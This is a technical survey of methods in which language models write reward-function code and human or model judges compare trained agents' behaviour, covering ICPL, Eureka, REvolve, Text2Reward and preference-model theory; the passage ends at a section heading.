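# Learning reward functions from human judgements of agent behaviour when a language model proposes the rewards

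## Reward functions, recorded behaviour and human comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each step, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings higher numbers. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, and somebody has to supply it. This is easy in chess, where the agent can get one point for a win. It can be the hardest part of building a robot that carries a tray past people without alarming them, because the designer can recognise good behaviour but has no formula for it.

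In one recent approach, a language model writes several reward functions as computer code, and an agent trains on each one. People compare recordings of the trained agents, and the model uses their choices to write a new batch. Researchers call the general loop of proposing a reward, training on it, judging the behaviour and revising the reward "iterative reward design". People used to do all of it by hand, and many still do.

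### A humanoid that should jump like a person

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated humanoid the task of jumping like a real human. The body has 21 joint angles. At each time step, the agent receives the torso's position and speed, the joint angles, the contact forces on the legs and some other readings, and sends back a command for every joint. Its policy is the rule that turns these readings into commands. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy in its environment, usually shown to people as a short video.

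At the start of training, the policy makes the agent do little more than twitch. The reward function scores every step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total score over time rather than the score at any single moment.

An obvious first attempt is to reward the humanoid for getting off the ground. *ICPL* (2024), a version of the same work, calls the behaviour seen most often the "leg-lift jump". The humanoid raises one leg to bring up its centre of mass, pushes off with the other, and lowers the first leg late to stay in the air longer. This meets the minimal definition of a jump, because the humanoid leaves the ground, but hardly anybody would say that it jumped like a person. In one trial, a volunteer passed over a leg-lift jump that cleared the floor and picked a recording in which the humanoid seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground.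 A formula based on height would have ranked the leg-lift jump higher.

To write the volunteer's standard as a formula, a designer would have to specify how far the knees bend, what the hips do, how the two legs share the push, in what order these movements happen, and how much each counts relative to jump height. Someone watching the video can judge the jump without specifying any of this. Yu and colleagues reasonably remark that human-like jumping "lacks easily quantifiable criteria".

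The gap between reward scores and human judgement predates rewards proposed by language models. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on the hand-written reward from a standard test environment. It reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. A second walker, trained with 200 human comparisons, used both legs in a gait that the researchers found more natural.

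People can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it, but they do not recognise it perfectly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, two of the researchers rated rollouts. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether a task got done and at 0.54 on whether it got done naturally. Two raters are very few, but "like a person" looks like a standard on which people agree mainly in obvious cases.

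### The reward design problem

If an agent can earn full reward for the wrong behaviour, some standard other than the reward must make that behaviour wrong. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines such a standard. Its definition involves an agent, a range of environments in which the agent should do well, and a set of possible reward functions. The agent learns in an environment under one of these reward functions, producing a history of everything it did. A separate fitness function scores that history. The optimal reward function is the one whose histories have the highest average fitness.

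Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, use a more compact notation, which they adapt from a later paper by Singh's group. Write R for a reward function, A(R) for the policy that training on R produces, and F for the fitness of a policy. The problem is then to

choose R so as to maximise the expected value of F(A(R)).

The agent learns from R and never sees F, which is what the designer cares about. The designer can affect F only by choosing R and then training the agent on it for a whole run.

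The main experiment of Singh and colleagues shows that the best R need not be F. Their agent lives on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Every step on which it is not hungry adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with a one-in-ten chance per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Reward functions that rewarded only being fed did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst, which is not part of the fitness function. Fitness peaked when these two values differed by 0.04, and some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

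A small reward for the intermediate step helped because the agent started with no knowledge and had only 75,000 time steps to learn that water leads to food. An agent with unlimited time would have worked this out without the extra reward. In a second experiment, the best reward function rewarded a hungry agent for opening boxes, even though the boxes contained no food for the first half of its life.

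A reward function may contain terms for things nobody cares about, and those terms may be what makes it work, so it can't be read as a list of its designer's values. Whether a reward function is good also depends on the learner, so judging it requires training that learner on it and looking at the result, rather than only reading it.

F can be anything that scores behaviour, including an opinion. In experiments it is usually the benchmark score, the measure of success that a test environment assigns to a trained policy. This is convenient, but somebody had to write that measure too, so the original difficulty remains. The Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers examined a set of simulated humanoid tasks and their reference rewards, which are written by hand and withheld from the language model. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all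 nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. For a task like jumping in a human way, the only F that anyone fully trusts is the judgement of the people watching.

### How experts go wrong

Traditionally, a specialist writes R, trains an agent with it, looks at the resulting behaviour and adjusts R. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had arrived at their latest reward function this way. The researchers then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour with a version of the hungry-thirsty grid. Participants had to choose only the four reward numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. Of the submitted rewards, 53% failed to encode the task, because in some layouts the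 policy that was best by the participant's reward was not best by the task's own measure. The researchers could assess 22 participants for overfitting, and 15 of them had overfitted, in the sense that they had dropped a reward that did much better than their final one under at least one standard algorithm.

A likely cause, based on the interviews, is that most participants (83%) graded each state by how good it seemed and forgot that the algorithm adds up the grades. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasonably thinking this was better than being both. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for professional robotics, because the study used one toy grid problem and counted people as experts after a single course in the subject. But the same mistake is easy to make in other settings, such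 as with a humanoid robot, which has far more than four states to grade.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

If people are poor at writing R and fairly good at recognising F, it makes sense to ask them only to recognise F. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this on a larger scale than earlier work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They focused on tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human one.

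Their system ran three processes at the same time. The agent acted and learned from the current estimate of the reward. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The system also trained a neural network to estimate the reward from all the answers so far, assuming that people are more likely to choose the clip with the higher total reward. A request to say which of two recordings is better is called a preference query.

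With 700 queries per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, for which the researchers used 5,500 queries. The agents learned substantially on most games, but on one, with human answers, they failed to get past the first level. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 queries that took less than an hour of a researcher's time. The hired judges took three to five seconds on average to answer a query.

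Two details of these experiments bear on who decides what a learned reward contains. When the researchers collected all comparisons at the beginning of training, the network captured only part of the true reward, and agents exploited what it missed. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played endless identical rallies. Judges therefore have to keep seeing new behaviour as the agent changes, because they cannot object to behaviour they have not seen. In another experiment, a four-legged robot learned better from human comparisons than from comparisons generated from the true reward. The researchers attribute this to having asked the judges to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". That criterion came from the written instructions and reached the learned reward through the judges' comparisons.

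### The cost of starting from nothing

The network in this method starts with no knowledge of what a leg or a button is, so it must learn what to reward entirely from answers that each carry at most about one bit of information. Yu and colleagues say that even a task as simple as pressing a button takes over 10,000 labelled comparisons, citing *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that includes a button-pressing task for a simulated arm. At three to five seconds per answer, 10,000 comparisons would take eight to fourteen hours to label.

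Nobody sat through it. Lee and colleagues considered real people too slow for testing algorithms and used simulated judges, which are formulas that stand in for a person and, in the simplest version, always prefer the recording with the higher known score. (They also built versions that make mistakes on purpose, and the algorithms often did badly with those.)

Some other figures are much smaller than 10,000. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, 50 queries were enough for a backflip and 200 for a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. The judges were the researchers, who knew the method well, and success meant that the behaviour looked right to them. Matching the score of an agent that trains on the true reward is a stricter test, and *PEBBLE* needed around 1,400 answers from a simulated judge to pass it on the harder walking tasks. The number of answers needed to learn a reward from nothing therefore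 depends a good deal on what counts as having learned it, but it is high enough to make a head start attractive.

### Rewards as code

Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about robots, bodies and physics, and they can write programs. Three systems from 2023 used that knowledge and skill to produce rewards. In Language to Rewards, as Ma and colleagues describe it, one model filled in a template that described the desired motion in words, and a second turned the description into calls to reward components that people had written in advance. In Text2Reward and Eureka, the model wrote the whole reward function as a program and revised it based on how training went.

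Eureka gave the model, GPT-4, a one-line task description and the parts of the environment's source code that define its variables, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 returned reward code, which is a reward function written as a program, usually a weighted sum of named terms. One example, for a robot hand that must turn an object, adds 0.5 times a term for correct rotation and 0.3 times a term for keeping the fingertips close, and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. Ma and colleagues found that such rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, as measured by the benchmark score. Eureka picked the winning rewards in each round using the benchmark's own formula, so this result involved no human comparisons. That method works only where such a formula exists. No such formula exists for jumping like a person, so Yu and colleagues had human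 judges pick the winners instead.

Unlike with a neural reward model, anyone can read reward code and see what it rewards, but the code can refer only to quantities that the program has access to. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of getting rewards out of language models in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, on tasks from web pages to robot arms. How well reward code did depended largely on whether the environment supplied symbolic features, which are named variables such as a position or a speed.

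### Grounding and criteria

This report distinguishes grounding, which the language model contributes, from criteria, which end up in the reward function. Grounding is the link the model makes between the words of a task and quantities that can be measured in the environment. It draws on the model's training, the task description and the environment's code. Criteria are the features of behaviour that raise or lower the reward, together with their weights.

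The jumping humanoid shows both. This is the second-round reward from the trial that ended in a human-like jump, rewritten as a formula from the code in *ICPL*:

R = exp(u / 0.05) + exp(−d / 0.1) + exp(−f / 1.0) + exp(−|q| / 0.05)

Here u is how far the torso has risen since the last step (zero if it has sunk), d is how far it has moved horizontally, f is the total contact force on both legs, and q is the average angle of the knees and ankles. The divisors set how sharply each term responds, and since the four terms enter the sum equally, the divisors act much like weights. The model sensibly translated "jump" into upward movement of the torso. It apparently translated "like a real human" into staying on the spot, keeping the contact force on the legs low and controlling the joint angles. A comment in the code says the last term encourages "proper leg extension and contraction", but the term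 is largest when the joint angles average out at the neutral position.

The formula has no term for using two legs, and it barely distinguishes between them because it adds their forces and averages their joints. The volunteer, however, had been choosing candidates that used both legs from the first round. Over six rounds the model kept the same four terms and changed mainly the divisors. By the end the humanoid bent both legs, lowered its upper body and jumped more or less as people do. The new divisors may have favoured that movement, or some candidates may have happened to learn it and the volunteer kept selecting them, but we cannot tell which from a single trial.

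The volunteer and the model also had different information. The volunteer saw videos but no force readings, while the model was given variable names, code and the numerical values of each term over the course of training, but no videos. Yu and colleagues left one task, a robotic dog that follows random commands, out of their human trials because viewers could not tell from the video whether it was obeying. In the simulated care tasks of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to judge from a recording, so people judging from video cannot reliably penalise excessive force.

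The criteria in a reward produced by this loop might come from the people who judged, from what the language model already assumed about the task, or from the limits of what either could observe. The central question about the method is which of these sources the criteria come from, and under what conditions. Yu and colleagues attribute their gains to both the model's grounding and the refinement through preferences. Testing that claim requires knowing exactly what the judge passes to the model in each round.

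## How judged rollouts are turned into a revised reward function

Someone who has watched six videos of a humanoid trying to jump could say a lot about which attempts look right and why. Most methods collect only a small part of this feedback, so the language model never receives the rest. The methods differ mainly in which feedback they collect, since the rest of the procedure is nearly always the same.

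### The common loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* fits 14 published methods into one framework, and most of them share the same stages. A language model writes one or more candidate rewards from a task description and some information about the environment. A program checks that the code runs, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward that passes. A judge then assesses the rollouts, and the method selects one or more rewards to keep. The language model receives the selected code and some feedback on it in a new prompt, and writes the next batch.

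The language model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn about the judge's preferences only from text in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The older method of Christiano and colleagues instead uses new judgements to retrain the network that estimates the reward. With fixed weights, a judgement can affect the next reward by determining which candidate the model revises or by giving the model information about what to change. Feedback in the prompt can lead the model to write a term that no earlier candidate contained, while selection alone can only favour what it has already written.

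Usually, the only check on the code is whether it runs. ICPL keeps requesting rewards until it has six that run. Eureka draws 16 independently, which makes it likely that at least one will run. If each had a 70% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 crashed would be about 0.3%. Other systems return the error message to the model for repair. None of these methods catches code that runs but does the wrong thing. For example, a robot-hand reward printed by Ma and colleagues includes a penalty for spinning too fast. For any spin speed v above 0.5, it subtracts 0.2 × exp(−5(v − 0.5)), which is 0.2 just over the threshold and about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. The penalty shrinks almost to zero as the object spins faster, which is presumably the opposite of the intended effect.

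Training takes the most computation because every candidate that passes the check needs its own run. ICPL trains 30 policies in less than a day on one graphics processor. REvolve, an evolutionary method, trains 112 policies. For its driving task, each batch of 16 takes about 50 hours on 16 processors, so the whole search takes roughly two weeks. Because training requires so much computation, the batches are small and judges see few kinds of behaviour.

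### ICPL: the best and the worst video

*ICPL* introduces In-Context Preference Learning. In each round, the model (GPT-4o in the human trials) writes six candidate rewards, and a policy is trained on each. A person then watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst.

The next prompt contains the code of both rewards, one as a good example and one as a bad example. A program inserts the values that each of their terms took during training, along with the same record for the winners of all earlier rounds. A second language model describes how each past winner differed from the one before it, and this description is also added to the prompt. The first model then writes six more rewards. A standard run has five rounds.

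The term values help the model identify which parts of a reward had an effect. For example, if the contact-force term in a jumping reward hardly changed during training, the agent may have been unable to affect it or had too little incentive to, and the model might rescale it. The prompt doesn't include the reason for the person's choice. When the volunteer preferred a humanoid that was trying to jump with both legs, the model was told only that one program was good and another was bad. It had to infer from the two formulas and their term values what the volunteer had seen in the videos, and two formulas usually differ in several ways.

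Yu and colleagues define the goal more strictly than this procedure suggests. A policy satisfies a preference if it is more likely to produce the preferred rollout than the rejected one, and the best reward is the one whose trained policy most fully satisfies the collected preferences. The loop never calculates these probabilities. It prompts the language model with examples to write a better reward function, so whether the rewards move towards the judge's preferences has to be tested experimentally. In many of those experiments, a simulated judge picks the candidates with the highest and lowest benchmark scores, but the prompt doesn't include the scores.

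To compare human effort across methods, the paper converts these choices into preference queries. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one video. Finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. That makes nine per round and 45 over five rounds, and choosing the overall best from the five round winners takes another four, for a total of 49. With K candidates per round and N rounds, the number of queries is

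Q = N[(K − 1) + (K − 2)] + (N − 1) = 2N(K − 1) − 1.

This overstates how much the model learns from the person, though it is a reasonable measure of the person's effort. No round follows the fifth, so the choice of worst video in that round has no effect, and the final choice among the winners only determines which reward the method returns. The model therefore receives four pairs of choices. Each pair has 30 possible outcomes (six options for the best, then five for the worst), which is just under five bits of information. Over a whole run, the person gives the model at most about 20 bits, as much as 20 yes-or-no answers. Everything else in the final reward has to come from the task description, the environment's code, the training records, the model's prior knowledge or chance.

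### REvolve: ratings and ticked boxes

Eureka revises only the winning reward function from each round, and ICPL also builds its next prompt mainly around its winners. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that revising only the winner discards weaker rewards too early and can settle on a mediocre solution. For example, a driving reward might lose because the car crashes, even though the car steers well and the steering term is worth keeping.

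REvolve therefore keeps many rewards and makes new ones from them. GPT-4 first writes 16 rewards, each a sum of terms whose number and form it chooses. A program trains a policy on each, gets a fitness score for it from people, and assigns the rewards at random to 13 separate populations. To make a new reward, the program picks a population and then one or two parents from it, with fitter ones more likely to be chosen. Half the time it asks GPT-4 for a mutation, which changes a single term of one parent, and otherwise it asks for a crossover, which combines the best terms of two parents.

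The new reward joins its population only if its fitness is at least the population's average. Hazra and colleagues chose the average rather than the maximum to preserve variety. Rewards occasionally migrate between populations, and after seven generations the method returns the fittest one. Thirteen populations is a lot for 16 rewards. If the program assigns the rewards uniformly at random, about eight populations will typically start with one member or none, so crossover will have few rewards to combine at first. The Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers cut the number of populations to three when they ran REvolve with eight candidates per round.

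The fitness scores come from paired videos. In each generation, ten people each judge 20 pairs of driving videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds, and choose the better one or declare a tie. That makes 200 comparisons per generation and 1,400 over seven generations, against ICPL's 49. A program converts the answers into Elo ratings, a system designed for ranking chess players. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings σ(A) and σ(B), the expected score of A against B is

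E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ(B) − σ(A)) / 400)),

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual score and its expected score.

For example, a separate group of judges produced ratings of 1575 for the best driving policy from REvolve and 1499 for the best from a version of Eureka that used human feedback. With a gap of 76 points, the expected score of the higher-rated policy is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.19)), or 0.61, so it should win about 61% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. If it wins the next comparison, it gains 12.6 points and the other policy loses as many. If it loses, it drops 19.4 points, because an unexpected result is stronger evidence that the ratings were wrong.

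A rating has meaning only relative to the other policies in the pool. Hazra and colleagues therefore pair new videos with videos from earlier generations and update all the ratings together. Comparing videos also means that judges do not have to adjust an absolute scale as the driving improves. On such a scale, a car that stays on the road for a minute might deserve nine out of ten in the first generation and three in the last.

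An Elo rating shows how good a policy looked to the judges, but not why. The judges therefore also tick boxes for aspects of the driving that they found satisfactory or in need of improvement. A template turns the ticks into sentences, which GPT-4 receives with the parent's code. ICPL doesn't give its model reasons like these. However, the researchers wrote the list of boxes, so they supply some of the criteria themselves. A judge who dislikes something that has no box can lower the policy's rating but can't explain the objection to GPT-4.

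### Typed comments in Text2Reward and Eureka

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), users give feedback in their own words and make no comparisons. GPT-4 receives the task, an outline of the environment that an expert has written as Python classes, and a list of useful mathematical functions. In one version, it also receives an expert's reward for the most similar stored task. GPT-4 writes a single reward, and the system runs the code and returns any errors until it works. After training, the user sees a video and a learning curve, but not the code, and types a comment that goes into the next prompt.

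Suppose a robot opens a cabinet by pulling on the edge of the door, which could damage the door and the robot. The user can write "use the door handles". Xie and colleagues asked for a reward that would make a four-legged robot lie down, but the instruction did not specify which way up, so the user had to add that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up".

A comment like this states a criterion directly. To convey the same thing by choosing between videos, the person would need at least one video in which the agent happened to use the handle, and the model would still have to infer that the handle was the reason for the choice. But typed comments require the person to know what is wrong and put it into words, which is easy for a door handle but hard for a gait that just looks odd. In these experiments, the researchers typed the comments themselves, and they knew what sort of comment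 a language model could use.

To turn even a clear comment into code, GPT-4 has to choose which variable represents the handle, how close the gripper should come to it, and how much this matters relative to opening the door. If the environment's outline had no variable for the handle's position, the model could at best use a proxy. The user never sees the code, so they can only find out how the model interpreted the comment by watching the next video.

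Eureka, which usually judges behaviour by the benchmark's formula, runs for five rounds and generates 16 rewards in each. After each round, the prompt contains the code of the best reward and a "reward reflection", which lists the value of every reward term and the benchmark score at intervals during training. Ma and colleagues include the separate terms because the language model can't tell from a single score which part of the reward helped, and because the same reward can work with one learning algorithm and fail with another.

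In the robot-hand example, the model raised the constant that sets how sharply the rotation term responds, from 20 to 30. It replaced a raw distance to the fingertips with an exponential of that distance, limited to between zero and one, and added the spin penalty.

For a humanoid that had to learn to run, Ma and colleagues let a person write the reflection. The person described the behaviour they wanted and the corrections needed, and this text replaced the formula's feedback. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the first round's output with a reward function written by human experts, so that human criteria entered the loop as code. They suggest from the results that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward from them. If so, people should name the variables and describe what is wrong with the behaviour, and leave the reward function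 to the model. Typed comments divide the work in roughly this way.

### A model judge between the candidates and the person

If a person has to watch every candidate, their time limits how many rewards a search can try. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used models for most of this work. The researchers, most of them at Sony AI, wanted a car in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They kept this description vague to limit how much of their own idea of a good reward it contained.

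In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, first as descriptions in English and then as code with a weight for each term. It receives the names, types and comments of the game's variables, but not the code that runs the game, so it has to rely on its knowledge of physics and racing. A screening step keeps five of the ten, and the system trains an agent on each.

The model judge is GPT-4.1, which can process images. It receives up to three minutes of each agent's driving, split into 15-second clips, along with frame-by-frame data from the game. It describes the clips of two agents side by side. A language model then reads all the descriptions and must name the better agent; it cannot call a tie. Five agents make ten pairs, and a statistical ranking based on the results determines the winner.

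A person watches only that winner and types comments. The next prompt includes these comments, presented as "ground truth", along with the winner's code and the values of its terms at every hundredth epoch of training. The model may change a weight or rewrite, remove or add a term, but the instructions discourage large changes. One of the researchers wrote all the comments in these experiments. In a variant with no human feedback, a language model's description of the winner replaced the comments.

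Over four rounds, the person has to watch four agents instead of 20, but can no longer reinstate a reward that the model judge rejected. If the model judge gave more weight to speed than to courtesy, the person would see the fastest car each time and could criticise its lack of courtesy, but would never see the more courteous car it had beaten. The arrangement is therefore limited by how closely model judges agree with people. In ICPL, the person sees all six candidates, so no other judge filters the behaviour first.

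Both judges also see only partly trained agents. To save time, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues train an agent on each candidate reward for 300 epochs and use the full 1,500 only for the reward from the last round. They consider the shorter training usually enough for choosing between agents, though most of the agents have probably not yet settled into their final behaviour.

### Screening rewards before training

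The screen that reduces ten rewards to five uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, a measure of how well a reward function agrees with preferences that are already on file. Suppose the system has stored n preferences, each a pair of recordings with a label for the better one. For a new candidate reward, a program calculates the average reward per step on both recordings (an average, because recordings differ in length) and notes which one scores higher. If the candidate agrees with the label on P of the n pairs, its coefficient is

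σ = (2P − n) / n.

This equals the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total. It is 1 for a reward that agrees with every label, −1 for one that disagrees with every label, and about 0 for one that assigns numbers at random. A reward that agrees on 24 of 30 pairs scores 0.6. The calculation needs only recorded states and actions, so it takes almost no compute compared with training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a similar check in another method, CARD, which trains on a new reward only if that reward scores stored successes above stored failures.

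The screen has no preferences to use in the first round, and each round adds only ten, so it never had more than 30 in any run. To test whether that was enough, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues pooled all 400 preferences from their ten runs and drew subsets of different sizes. For each subset, they checked how often the model judge had preferred the agent trained on the reward with the higher coefficient. The coefficient predicted the judge's preferences clearly better than chance only with around 100 preferences. They concluded that the screen probably contributed little to their main results. The number needed may be higher than 100, because each subset was tested on the same 400 preferences it was drawn from.

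The number of preferences may not be the only problem. The coefficient tests a reward on existing behaviour, but training produces an agent that looks for new ways to earn reward. A candidate could rank every old recording correctly and still reward a trick that no earlier agent had found. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet guarantees that better-aligned rewards produce better-liked agents. The labels also come from the model judge, so with enough data the screen would test new rewards against the model judge's preferences, without using the person's comments.

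### Fitting numbers to preferences

The coefficient measures agreement but leaves the reward as it is. Another approach is to adjust the numbers in the reward until the agreement improves. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers rollout A to rollout B as

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two rollouts. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, and it follows the same S-shaped curve as the Elo formula. The Gran Turismo system ranks its agents with this model as well, with one score per agent in place of a total reward. To fit a reward function, an algorithm looks for the numbers that make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible.

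In a made-up example, a driving reward equals progress minus w times jerkiness, with w = 0.5. Rollout A has 6 units of progress and 4 of jerkiness, and rollout B has 8 of each. Both total 4, so the preference model predicts that the judge is equally likely to choose either. If the judge prefers A, the smoother drive, the algorithm can raise w without a language model interpreting the preference. At w = 0.75 the totals are 3 and 2, and the predicted probability of choosing A rises to 73%.

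*R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) separates the structure of the reward code, which is the set of terms it has, from the numbers inside those terms. The language model mutates the structures. About a quarter of each batch is made without a language model, by copying a term from one stored reward into another.

To set the numbers in the reward function, the language model writes several critic functions, small programs that compare two stretches of behaviour. The method takes a vote among the critics, keeps the pairs with a confident answer, and refits the reward using those answers as labels. The earlier *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) also corrects a language model's wrong numbers, updating them periodically during training when rankings of the behaviour disagree.

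None of the labels in R\* come from people. The language model writes both the reward and the critics, so refitting aligns the reward with the model's interpretation of the task and adds no information about what people want. The only outside check is the benchmark score used to select the winning reward. The fitting step would work equally well with human labels, and it would then use every comparison, whereas ICPL passes on only the best and worst of each round. But refitting can only change the numbers in existing terms, so it could not have added a term for using both legs to the jumping reward.

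Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, get round this by adding a learned correction to a fixed reward. For a situation s and an action a, the agent receives

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a)).

The prior reward, r₀, exists before training starts. It can be a designer's rough guess, a reward learned from demonstrations, or reward code from a language model. In the language model case, GPT-5 wrote five candidates, and the researchers kept the one that worked best and froze it. The correction, r′, is a neural network that takes the situation, the action and the prior's score as inputs. The method fits the sum r₀ + r′ to preferences with the Bradley–Terry model.

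The rest follows the method of Christiano and colleagues. A judge compares short segments of one agent's behaviour, and the agent's reward keeps changing in response. In the main experiments the judge is simulated. The prior reward steers the agent towards the task from the start, so its early behaviour is worth comparing, whereas an agent with an untrained reward network mostly moves aimlessly at first.

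Cao and colleagues also limit the size of the correction. They rescale the language model's prior reward so that one standard deviation equals 1, and they confine the correction to the range from −1 to 1. The correction can therefore change the difference in reward between two situations by at most 2. If the prior rewards of two situations differ by more than two standard deviations, no number of human comparisons can reverse their order at a single step.

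ICPL and Text2Reward have no such limit, and the language model can rewrite the whole function after one round of feedback. But it can also misinterpret that feedback, whereas fitting a reward makes it match all the preferences as closely as its form allows. The residual method also makes the reward less readable. Anyone can read the prior reward if it is code, but the judges' contribution is encoded in a neural network without named criteria.

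The table below compares what each method shows the judge with what then reaches the language model.

| Method | What the judge sees | What the judge returns | What the language model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPL | Six videos per round | The best and the worst | Code of both rewards, the values of their terms during training, the records of past winners and the differences between them |
| REvolve | Pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds each | The better video or a tie, plus ticked boxes | Code of one or two parent rewards, with the ticks as sentences |
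| Text2Reward | A video of one policy and its learning curve | A typed comment | The comment, for use in revising the reward |
| Eureka, standard version | The measured performance of 16 policies (the judge is a formula) | A benchmark score for each | The winner's code, its score and the values of its terms during training |
| Eureka, with human feedback | The behaviour of the trained agent | A typed description of what to correct | The reward code and the typed text |
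| Gran Turismo, model judge | Clips and game data for pairs of agents | The better agent of each pair | No reasons; the choices determine which reward it revises |
| Gran Turismo, person | The winning agent only | A typed comment | The winner's code, the values of its terms during training and the comment |
| R\* | Recorded segments of behaviour (the judges are critic programs) | Votes on which segment is better | Benchmark scores and term values; the votes change the reward's numbers directly |
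| Residual reward models | Pairs of short segments | The better segment | Nothing once it has written the prior reward |

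## Theory: what a comparison can reveal about a reward

Someone who picks one video over another reveals which they prefer, but not why or by how much. To turn such choices into a reward, an algorithm needs a theory of how people choose. If the theory is wrong, more choices won't correct the reward. Even with the right theory, different rewards can fit the same choices equally well. People can also judge only what they notice.

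### Fitting a reward to choices

The usual theory is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier formula by e^R(A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

A judge picks A half the time if the scores are equal, 88% of the time if A leads by 2, and 98% of the time if A leads by 4. The judge therefore makes mistakes, mostly when the scores are close.

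Making the judge's actual choices as probable as possible means minimising the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, let μ be 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B, and 0.5 if they had no preference. Summed over all comparisons,

loss = −Σ [μ ln P(A over B) + (1 − μ) ln P(B over A)].

A reward under which the judge's choice had probability 0.88 adds 0.13 to the loss. One under which it had probability 0.12 adds 2.13.

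### Three accounts of what people compare

The formula doesn't specify what the score R measures. Most researchers use the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards during the recording. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people often judge differently. In its example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the second car's partial return below the first's, although most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving.

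Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. V(s) is the most reward an agent can expect from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a segment is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over its steps, which is zero if every decision was optimal. Lower regret is better, so the score in the formula is minus the regret.

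Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat a third quantity separately, the change in expected return:

(rewards during the segment + V(end)) − V(start).

The change in expected return equals minus the regret if each action has only one possible outcome, but the two differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 9 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so taking it has a regret of 0.5 whether it wins or loses. But a win raises the expected return by 9. A judge who goes by regret therefore tends to prefer the safe option to a winning gamble, while a judge who goes by the change in expected return almost always prefers the winning gamble.

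A small delivery task shows how much the choice of account can matter. The reward values come from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Each move subtracts 1, collecting a coin adds 1 and removes the coin, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the task. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 45. In segment A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects coins on the second and third. In segment B, it makes three moves towards the goal.

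| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves from the goal at the end | 8 | 2 |
| Best total still to come | 42 | 48 |
| Change in expected return | (−1 + 42) − 45 = −4 | (−3 + 48) − 45 = 0 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

A judge who goes by partial return picks A with probability 0.88, because A's partial return is 2 higher. A judge who goes by regret picks B with probability 0.98, because B's regret is 4 lower. The two judges will usually disagree, even though they want the same thing from the vehicle.

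### Reading choices by the wrong account

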